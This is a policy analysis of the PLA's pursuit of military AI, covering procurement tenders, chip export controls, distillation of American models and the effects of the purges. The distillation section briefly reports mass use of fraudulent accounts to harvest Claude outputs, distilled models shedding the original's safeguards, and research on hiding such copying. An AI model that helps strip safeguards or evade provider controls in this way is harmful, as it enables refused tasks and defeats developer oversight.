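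Fighter pilots already train with simulators linked to real aircraft. Halldale's *China Links Virtual and Real Fighter Training* describes a system in which pilots on the ground fly virtual J-20, J-16 and J-10C fighters alongside pilots in the air. This lets a few real aircraft take part in a much larger battle. Because people fly the virtual fighters, the system depends more on good data links than on AI.

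A planner that learns or tests its plans in simulation also inherits the simulator's errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that the simulator gives each missile an 80% chance of hitting a ship, independent of the others. If the PLA fires two missiles at each of 20 ships, each ship has a 96% chance of being hit, and about one would be expected to escape. If each missile's real chance is only 40%, the chance of hitting each ship falls to 64%, and about seven would be expected to escape. More runs of the same simulator would not reveal the error. The PLA would have to find it in live tests, and tests against its own targets may be a poor guide to an enemy's defences.

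### What the PLA asks industry for

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, about 12 a day. In such a request, or tender, a buyer describes what it needs and invites companies to bid. The study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

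The researchers used keyword searches and an LLM to select the requests from a larger collection, and the LLM also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals. The 9,000 requests include ones for virtual reality equipment, data management and factory robots, so the total reveals little about demand for targeting software. The published analysis focuses on command, communications, computing, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. The researchers left most robots, vehicles, satellites and training software for later work.

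The PLA asked for two broad kinds of decision support for command. One would collect news, social media and business data to forecast unrest, political tension and natural disasters. The other would help allocate resources, set objectives and coordinate forces. In one request, the PLA sought software that would automatically match intelligence from several sources by the target's location. For example, if a radar contact and an intercepted radio signal come from nearly the same place at the same moment, software can treat them as one ship. In another request, the PLA sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

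Many of the PLA's requests were for ways to find American ships and submarines or counter American satellites. It also wanted tools to recognise people by their face or walk, recover deleted data, and create or detect deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or sound. Some of these tools are for guarding bases and other security work inside China.

Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign that they were experiments and prototypes. They suggest that the PLA published such sensitive requests to reach commercial companies outside its usual suppliers. They found no requests for major weapons, but this is unsurprising in a collection with no secret documents, and those weapons may still use AI.

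Other researchers cannot easily check the study's quotations, a weakness it acknowledges. The requests are no longer online, and the study omits references to individual documents because they are sensitive, though its authors invite questions about them. The study also does not count requests by task or technique, since many are vague or cover several at once. It can therefore show that the PLA repeatedly asked for ship detection, but not whether the PLA wanted this more than, say, translation software.

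### From a request to a working system

A tender shows that some office in the PLA wanted a product and thought a company might supply it, but not that anyone won the contract, that the product worked, or that a unit used it. A patent application is even weaker evidence of use, because an inventor can describe a system without building it. Purchase records are better evidence, but a unit may buy software and then abandon it.

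| Use | System | Best public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | LLM that directs satellite image tools | researchers' experiments | research |
| Intelligence | LLMs for public sources | purchase records, a contractor's claim | probably in early use |
| Intelligence | LLM trained on intercepts and agents' reports | patent application | proposed |
| Planning | strike planner | CCTV film and report | in use, extent unknown |
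| Planning | tanker refuelling planner | reports of a trial and deployment | in use |
| Planning | control of more than 80 aircraft | tender | asked for |
| Planning | forecasts of world events | tenders | asked for |
| Simulation | linked fighter simulators | press reports | in use, role of AI unclear |
| Simulation | War Skull wargame | description of its second version | exists, military value uncertain |
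| Simulation | training scenarios written by LLMs | stated aim | sought |

The table probably leaves out some of what the PLA has in secret. It may also overstate how well the systems in use perform, because almost all the evidence comes from the people who built or bought them.

### False alarms and the human check

The PLA wants to find American ships, but even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms when few of the vessels it searches are warships. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector searches an area with 1,000 vessels, of which 20 are warships. If it catches 95% of the warships and wrongly flags 2% of the other vessels, it will flag 19 warships and about 20 other vessels.

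| | Warships | Other vessels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the area | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Flagged as warships | 19 | about 20 | about 39 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 960 | about 961 |

About half of the vessels the detector flags are not warships, even though it catches 95% of warships and wrongly flags only 2% of other vessels. This is because other vessels are so much more common that the false flags roughly equal the correct ones. Catching every warship would add only one to the list, while cutting the false flag rate from 2% to 0.2% would remove about 18 other vessels. When targets are rare, a buyer should therefore worry more about false flags than about the occasional miss.

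The software is still useful, because it leaves people with 39 vessels to examine instead of 1,000. But someone has to examine them before anyone fires a missile, since some of the false targets could be ferries or neutral ships. If a drone took a second look from another angle, with the same error rates but mistakes independent of the first look's, it would confirm about 18 of the 19 warships and, on average, fewer than one of the 20 false targets.

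A hurried officer is a much weaker check on the software. Checking 39 vessels at two minutes each takes 78 minutes. If the officer has only ten minutes for all of them, each gets about 15 seconds, which is often long enough to glance at the picture the software used but too short to find other evidence. The software has already put a box around the vessel and labelled it a warship, so agreeing is quicker than finding a reason to disagree. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily automation bias.

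Training can make the habit worse. If an exercise used the same detector on 500 warships and 500 other vessels, it would flag 475 warships and only ten of the others, so 98% of its alarms would be right. Officers would reasonably learn to trust it, but at sea, where warships are rare, about half of its alarms would be wrong. Fear of blame also encourages officers to accept alarms, because an officer who rejects a real target is solely responsible for the mistake, while one who accepts a false target can blame the software.

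The PLA's newspaper has said for years that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suspects that this promise may no longer hold. According to the CSET study by Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees decision-support systems partly as a remedy for weaknesses in its officer corps. This is a concern because an officer who needs the software due to poor judgement or little experience is also less likely to notice when it is wrong.

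Exercises could measure how well officers check the software's targets. The organisers could add ten false targets to the software's list without telling the officers and count how many they approved. If the officers approved eight when they had ten minutes and only two when they had an hour, the PLA would know that the extra time was worth having.

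## Where does the PLA get its AI models, chips and suppliers?

The PLA buys AI from state-owned defence companies, universities and hundreds of younger technology firms. It has asked suppliers for systems built on Chinese language models and for American-designed chips. Some of its researchers have trained small models on answers generated by American models.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is China's policy of making civilian firms, universities and technology serve the armed forces, and the reverse. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, to help the economy and make them more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi made it a central part of his defence policy.

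Under Xi the policy is mainly meant to let the PLA draw on civilian research and money, and to force the old arms makers to compete with newcomers. Beijing has made it easier for civilian firms to bid for military contracts, with mixed success. Officials now use the term less often in public, for unclear reasons, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the goals.

The PLA can also use a civilian company's products without dealing with the company. A reseller can buy commercial drones and supply them to a brigade, and a military laboratory can download a publicly released AI model. So while a contract with the PLA is good evidence of a link, the lack of one doesn't prove that the PLA isn't using a company's products.

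### Who wins the contracts?

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. An award notice names the winner of a contract, so it is stronger evidence than a request for proposals. As in CSET's study of requests, they searched with keywords and an LLM and defined AI broadly. They also used LLMs to extract names and prices, and checked a sample by hand.

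3,789 organisations bid for these contracts and 1,560 won at least one. The researchers studied the 338 that had won two or more, crediting a subsidiary's contracts to its parent where they could. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were nontraditional vendors, which won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

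State companies remain major suppliers alongside the start-ups. Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned or were research institutions with defence ties. The leading state companies were CETC, whose logo appears on the Atlas swarm launcher, the space and missile group CASC, and Norinco, which makes land weapons. Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also did well, as did the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities close to the arms industry. The 764 contracts went to about 250 firms, or roughly three each over two years, and 25 organisations won 23% of the total.

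Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. The PLA published 1,249 notices from May to December 2024, up 20% from 1,039 in the same months of 2023, although the study's text gives the increase as 16%. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5%. Part of the increase could be due to the PLA publishing a larger share of its contracts, since nobody outside the PLA knows what that share is.

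The researchers relied on what companies disclosed about their owners to label suppliers "nontraditional", and they expect that many of these firms have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The study also doesn't cover classified contracts. State companies with long experience of secret work probably win most of those, so the public notices may overstate how much of the PLA's AI comes from newcomers.

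Landship Information Technology builds AI into military vehicles, including Norinco's, according to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2025). In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them. State media had already shown armed robot dogs from the civilian maker Unitree in military drills. Unitree did not answer questions about its work for the PLA.

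This mix of suppliers makes sanctions harder to apply. The US government can list a few large state companies by name, but McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions were not under US sanctions. A US rule would have applied some restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates as well, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, suspended it until 9 November 2026 and may extend the suspension.

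### Requests for Chinese models and American chips

Training a leading AI model from scratch takes thousands of AI chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far fewer for each user. The PLA can therefore benefit from American-designed chips without owning any, if a Chinese company trains a model on them and the PLA runs it on other hardware.

McFaul and Bresnick found both routes in three years of PLA procurement documents for their April 2026 article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The PLA requested systems that use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-technology company iFlytek. Many of these models, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips. Hundreds of requests were for the chips themselves, mostly Nvidia's. The table gives some examples from the article.

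| Date | What the PLA asked for | Purpose given |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips | work by a PLA unit |
| March 2025 | a cyber training system that connects to DeepSeek and other models | practising attacks on networks |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips | electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Alibaba models |
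| July 2025 | a server with Nvidia H20 chips | simulating a "demonstration and verification system" |
| August 2025 | a system built on a DeepSeek model | translation, writing documents, analysing flight paths and images |

The larger of the two models in the May 2025 request, DeepSeek-70B, has about 70 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can just hold the model. Sixteen chips are enough to run several copies or adapt the model to a special task, but far too few to train a leading model from scratch, so the laboratory was relying on Chinese companies to have done that training.

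Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons and does not need them to build up its forces. This is partly plausible, since many of the documents require domestic technology and no army wants to depend on a supplier that an enemy government can cut off. But the requests show that the PLA has some interest in American chips. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents cannot show how many the PLA uses. A laboratory may also want Nvidia hardware for research even if no weapon will use it.

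### What US export controls cover

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly since. A licence requirement introduced in November 2023 also covers sales to Chinese companies' branches abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters of this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

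By then the policy had become more lenient for some chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, let officials consider applications to export the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, case by case and with security conditions. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

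In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, but did not say why or for how long.

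The Chinese government was also blocking the chips, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. These figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion, which would buy only 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. The Hong Kong stock may be smaller than reported, or it may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold.

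Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Reuters' *China’s tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025) cites a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence.

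The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them, in one data centre or several linked ones. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's aim, which is to make it harder for such companies to "train advanced SI models". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's term here for AI. Renting 16 chips, the number the PLA laboratory wanted, would use about 2% of the limit. The rule could slow the companies whose models the PLA uses, but it would do much less to stop a small military project.

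| Route to American-designed chips | US position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sale to a customer in China | licence needed; case-by-case review for the H200, which Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Sale to a Chinese company's branch abroad | licence needed |
| Sale to a foreign data centre that rents to Chinese companies | licence needed above the limit |
| Sale to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | licence needed because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered customers |

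The November rule also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had already stopped enforcing. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some models' weights, the parameters that make up a trained model.

### How far have Chinese chips replaced Nvidia's?

Nvidia had about 95% of China's market before the controls, Huang told the Associated Press in an interview quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it had 34% of the market for data-centre AI chips and the Chinese company Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia still shipped 678,000 of these chips to China in those six months, according to the same IDC report, cited in China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground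 in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). That was 44% fewer than a year earlier, which implies shipments of about 1.2 million then.

In late September Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that the company's Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report. IDC's figures stop at the end of June, so Huawei could have overtaken Nvidia over the summer. But Huawei has an interest in making the claim, and it admitted in its own press release that Nvidia's share is hard to measure.

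Sales figures are also a poor measure of computing power. If each Nvidia chip did twice as much work as a Huawei chip (a made-up ratio), 34 Nvidia chips would do the work of 68 Huawei chips, more than double the 28 that Huawei sold. Training is harder to move to new hardware than inference because it requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly for weeks without failing. Li (2026) describes this division in its headline, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to use more Chinese chips for inference, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Another developer, Zhipu, is reportedly training models on Huawei chips.

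The PLA probably needs the best foreign chips less than China's AI companies do. Most of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick describe are for running or adapting finished models, which slower chips can often do if the buyer installs more of them. Drones are an exception because they have little room or power for extra chips, which is one reason PLA researchers want smaller models.

### How distillation works

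Distillation means training a smaller AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common in the AI industry, and companies often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

In the older form of distillation, the student model learns from the teacher model's probabilities. Suppose the teacher classifies a picture of a ship as 70% likely to be a destroyer, 28% a frigate and 2% a ferry. A human label would read only "destroyer". The teacher's probabilities also show that the ship looks much more like a frigate than a ferry, and training adjusts the student until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. Because each picture comes with more information, the student can learn more from the same number of pictures.

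Users of a commercial language model usually see only its text, so those who want to train another model on its output collect its written answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described such a project in November 2024, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

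The most valuable answers include the teacher model's reasoning. A student model trained only on final answers may learn to imitate them but still be unable to solve a slightly different problem. Training it on the intermediate steps as well gives it a method to imitate. Developing the ability to reason from scratch is expensive, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation allows the result of one costly query to be reused repeatedly.

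Distillation can copy selected skills from a leading model, but not everything that model can do, and developers still need chips to train and run the student model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

### What military researchers have published

On 30 July 2026, the day of Xi's speech, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026). Reuters also used Cheung's research in an investigation, which AsiaOne carried as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Reuters checked the more than 60 Chinese papers Cheung had analysed and found about two dozen more military-linked cases, for a total of more than 80 papers and patents.

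The clearest military case comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Its researchers wanted software to summarise computer code, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write code summaries, then used those summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. They reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

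It is uncertain what kind of unit this is. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, whose unit numbers begin with 96. SiliconANGLE (2026) goes further, calling it the PLA's main cyberwarfare group. The paper's subject doesn't show which description is right, because missile units also write and maintain software.

In two other cases, Chinese institutions with security ties used American models. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, had OpenAI's InstructGPT write eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They reported that this greatly improved their own model. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for software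 that sorts text. They suggested using the software to monitor social media and moderate content.

Some of the papers with the most direct military uses may not involve American models. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video even after losing contact with its operators. The Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for target recognition in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Reuters does not identify an American model as the source for distillation in either case. Engineers often distil their own models, so the more than 80 papers and patents do not necessarily all involve copying American AI.

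Cheung also reports that some Chinese researchers are studying how to make such copying harder to detect. However, several of the study's endnotes do not match its text, which makes individual claims harder to check. For example, the note for the claim about Claude at the North University of China cites a paper on attacks against military command systems. The notes seem to be misnumbered, since other notes list papers that fit better.

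A team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested several Chinese models for signs of distillation. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Anthropic's Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. This may be a sign of distillation, but a model can also pick up such statements from the huge number of conversations with American chatbots that people have posted online.

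### Theft or standard practice?

American AI companies accuse Chinese ones of collecting their models' answers on a huge scale, in breach of their terms of use. In a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of stealing its intellectual property and getting around its geographical restrictions, according to Fox News. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to the law and policy site Just Security. These accusations come from competitors of the accused firms and concern commercial laboratories, not the PLA.

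The US government took up the complaint in April, when the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later threatened sanctions. US officials were more careful in private, telling Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property.

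Chinese officials replied in Chengdu that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no specific commitments. Beijing has publicly accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and argued that American firms do similar things. Moonshot denied that it had used distillation to build its Kimi K3 model. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about Chinese progress.

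The American position also has critics outside China. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Anthropic's complaint ironic because the company had trained its own models on internet data without asking permission. This is a fair objection to the word "theft", but it doesn't settle whether a customer who accepted a company's terms has broken them.

The legal case against distillation is weaker than American statements suggest, because distillation as such is not illegal. A scholar at Xiangtan University, cited by Cheung, argues that the companies' clauses against it are practically impossible to enforce because copyright protects how something is expressed, not what it does. The scholar wants China to let its developers distil foreign models for a fixed fee, even if the owners object. Whatever a court would decide about copyright, a company can still close an account that breaks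 its rules.

### How much does distillation help the PLA?

Cheung sees distillation as a way for the PLA to get expensive reasoning skills into small models that it controls. Anthropic says a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards and could then help with tasks that the original would refuse. The papers may understate how far the PLA has gone with distillation. Chinese journals take a year or two to publish, so work that appeared in 2025 often used models from 2023 or 2024, and the most sensitive projects may never be published.

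There are also good reasons to think the military value of distilling Western models is overstated. GPT-3.5 and InstructGPT both date from 2022 and are far weaker than models anyone can now download. Summarising code and sorting social media posts are useful office tasks, but very different from planning an attack. None of the published experiments shows that a unit uses the resulting model, and a student model that does well in a paper may fail on the messy data of a real headquarters. Even Cheung describes the role of distillation in China's AI as "not decisive".

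The same disagreement exists about China's AI industry as a whole. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one of several factors, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry but does not tell companies to copy American models.

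The PLA's reason for distilling a model is often secrecy or size rather than a lack of good Chinese AI. A headquarters cannot send classified documents to a company abroad, and a drone cannot carry the servers a large model needs. Distilling from a Chinese "teacher" model can solve both problems. American officials would reply that the teacher may itself have been distilled from an American model, in which case the PLA would still be benefiting indirectly from American AI.

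An experiment could measure how much the PLA gains from access to American models. Researchers could train one model on an American model's answers and another on a Chinese model's answers, then test both on the same military tasks. If the first did much better, access to American models would matter a great deal to the PLA. If the two did about equally well, blocking that access would do the PLA little harm, at least until American models pulled further ahead.

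## What holds the PLA back?

The PLA's hardest problems concern people and organisation. Xi's purges have left many of its top posts empty or temporarily filled, its officers are used to waiting for approval, almost none of them have fought in a war, and equipment from different services often does not connect. These problems have not visibly stopped China from testing new weapons, but they matter more for an intelligent military system, which needs honestly reported data, shared networks and officers who know when to doubt a machine. The shortage of advanced chips is a separate constraint, mainly for the companies training China's AI models.

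*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study of the PLA's weaknesses, takes its title from a Chinese expression for the bad habits of an army long at peace. It draws on documents and interviews with military personnel and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan, many of whom had dealt with the PLA directly, but only in peacetime. Although Jones and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, they found that the PLA had improved in almost every area. They also expected any armed forces, including America's, to struggle in a war between major powers.

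### Who has been removed

Xi appointed six officers to the CMC in 2022, and the Party has since expelled five of them. Official announcements give the sequence.

| Date | Announcement | People |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Politburo expels a former defence minister from the Party | Li Shangfu |
| 17 October 2025 | Defence ministry announces nine expulsions from the Party and the armed forces | He Weidong, a CMC vice-chairman; Miao Hua, head of political work; seven other officers |
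| 24 January 2026 | Defence ministry announces an investigation | Zhang Youxia, a CMC vice-chairman; Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department |
| 21 September 2026 | Party leaders expel both men from the Party and the armed forces | Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli |
| 29 October 2026 | Central Committee confirms 33 expulsions from the Party | 16 military figures, including Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli; several heads of arms companies |

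The September announcement, Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), gives only the men's former posts and a general charge of breaking discipline and the law. In a fuller statement, quoted in AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026), Xinhua accused them of being "disloyal and dishonest to the Party", helping others win promotion and taking an "enormous amount of money". Military prosecutors now have the cases. Outsiders cannot tell how much the expulsions were about money and how much about politics. Lim mentions an unconfirmed theory that both generals clashed with Xi over the pace of modernization, arguing that forces cannot learn to fight jointly on a political timetable.

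The October communiqué, published by Xinhua, names all 16 military figures. A Taiwanese report, 愛傳媒's *33人遭開除黨籍軍方占16人 解放軍報喊從嚴治黨* (2026), lists most of their former posts. The 16 include commanders of the army and of two of the five theatre commands, and the political commissar of the Eastern Theatre Command, opposite Taiwan. Three had held jobs related to intelligentization. Wang Peng ran the CMC's training department, Zhao Xiaozhe was deputy head of its science and technology commission, and Li Wei had been political commissar of the Strategic Support Force, which ran space, cyber and network units until the 2024 overhaul.

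The communiqué also confirmed the expulsion of leading figures from the arms industry, including Yu Jianfeng, former head of the state nuclear company, and Yuan Jie, former head of the missile maker CASIC. Scholars quoted in Radio Free Asia's *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026) thought most of the industry leaders were connected to Zhang Youxia. This is a plausible guess, since Zhang once headed the PLA's weapons procurement.

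A senior Party discipline official said the purge had "eliminated serious hidden dangers" in the armed forces, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026). But Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026) reported that in early December PLA units were still promising to remove harmful influences.

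### What the purges have done to weapons and readiness

Corruption can damage a force long before investigators find it. Jones and colleagues write that it could weaken the PLA in battle in ways such as defective weapons, poor quality control, invented maintenance records and false training certificates. But neither the Party nor outside analysts have published a list of programmes that the purges delayed or cancelled, so their effect on any particular drone or piece of software is unknown.

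There is also evidence that the damage has been limited. Bloomberg reported in July 2026, in an article carried by The Star, that the PLA's daily operations and technology appeared to have suffered less than its leadership. China had fired a ballistic missile from a submarine into the Pacific that month, and satellite images indicated that its shipyards had launched two new types of submarine during the year. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, draws a similar conclusion from the US Defense Department's annual assessment of December 2025, which found that China was still progressing towards its 2027 goal despite the purges.

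This evidence is enough to rule out paralysis, but it lags behind events. Engineers designed 2026's submarines years earlier, when many of the expelled officers and managers were still in their posts. If the purges disrupted projects that began in 2024 or 2025, the delays might not show until about 2030. The American assessment also came out a month before the investigation of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli.

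The purges might even improve some weapons by removing people who took bribes to accept bad ones, but that depends on who replaces them. Jones and colleagues could not tell whether Xi was promoting officers for their ability to fight or for their loyalty.

Lim cites an estimate from before late August that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership positions had permanent holders and nearly half had interim holders. The post of chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that Xi had by then put newly promoted full generals in charge of some key commands.

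Lim pointed out in August that a single plenum could refill the CMC. The October plenum promoted the one remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, to the Politburo, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). He has spent his career in discipline inspection and has never led troops in the field. The plenum appointed nobody else, so still only two of the seven seats were filled in early November (Mann, *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, 2026). That strengthens Lim's view that Xi is willing to leave seats empty. The obvious time to fill them is the Party congress in the second half of 2027, after the PLA's centenary.

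The disruption probably harms AI work more by slowing decisions than by losing knowledge. Someone senior has to tell the navy and the air force to use the same data standard, or cancel a favourite project that does not work. An acting department head who may be gone in six months has little reason to start that argument. Joel Wuthnow, a specialist on the PLA, thinks the disruption is temporary. In Lim's summary, Wuthnow worries more about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders will be in place but will have less standing to contradict Xi if he is too confident about a war.

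### Asking before shooting

Between 30 July and late November 2026, the PLA's newspaper published at least four articles on letting front-line commanders act without waiting for orders. DroneXL summarises three of them, drawing partly on a South China Morning Post report. The July article called mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations". Under mission command, a Western practice, a superior sets the objective and the subordinate chooses how to reach it. Dispersed units that receive no new orders would have to decide for themselves.

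On 18 October Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because troops had to seek approval "level by level". In an invented example, an enemy rocket launcher stops for 15 minutes. A company's drone finds it at once, but the battalion, the brigade and the group army must each approve the strike, and each takes six minutes. Permission arrives after 18 minutes, when the launcher has left. If the battalion could approve the strike alone, the company would have nine minutes left to carry it out.

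Shi and Zhao proposed that a front-line unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards. They wanted this partly for speed and partly because large, fixed command posts are easy to find and hit with long-range weapons. A unit that already has authority can keep fighting after its headquarters is destroyed.

In the article of 2 November, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute used the example of Delta, Ukrainian software that gives units a shared picture of the battlefield and its targets. They wrote that a unit can strike a target in its assigned area without asking again if a superior has delegated the authority beforehand. The superior still decides, but earlier and for a whole area instead of one target. "Time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower," they wrote. The US Army's secretary has told the Senate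 that his service cannot match Delta, so the PLA is not alone in wanting something like it.

The PLA's newspaper has published the idea, which makes it respectable but not policy. Xu and Feng's article appeared on the page for foreign armies, where writers can criticise Chinese habits by praising foreign ones. Shi and Zhao limited their proposal by keeping strategic and campaign-level operations under central command, and wrote that flexibility has "boundaries".

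### Party control and initiative

American analysts doubt that the Party will let junior officers make decisions, DroneXL reports. One reason is that each unit's commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, an officer who represents the Party, and a Party committee oversees major decisions. Chinese leaders value this arrangement because it keeps the armed forces loyal. Jones and colleagues think it could cause disagreement and confusion in combat and discourage quick action.

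The deeper difficulty is trust, because a battalion that can act without orders could also act against the Party's wishes, or by mistake start a fight that Beijing does not want. The purges also make officers cautious, since someone who has watched several superiors disappear will want a written order before taking a risk. Twelve days after Shi and Zhao's article, the PLA's newspaper told the armed forces, in a commentary on the plenum, to obey the Party's centre, the CMC and Xi, as 愛傳媒 reported. It also restated the "chairman responsibility system", the rule that gives Xi final authority over military affairs.

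Timothy Heath of RAND draws a much broader conclusion from the Party's role. He argues that the PLA has concentrated on preserving Communist rule, which does not necessarily make it good at fighting, as Preble, Cooper and Marlowe report in *Is The People’s Liberation Army Ready For a Fight Over Taiwan?*. Tirk (2026) argues the opposite in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*. Tirk collects official explanations for the purges, which include harm to the PLA's ability to fight as well as threats to the Party's control. These explanations are partly for show, but leaders who did not care whether the army could win would be unlikely to choose them.

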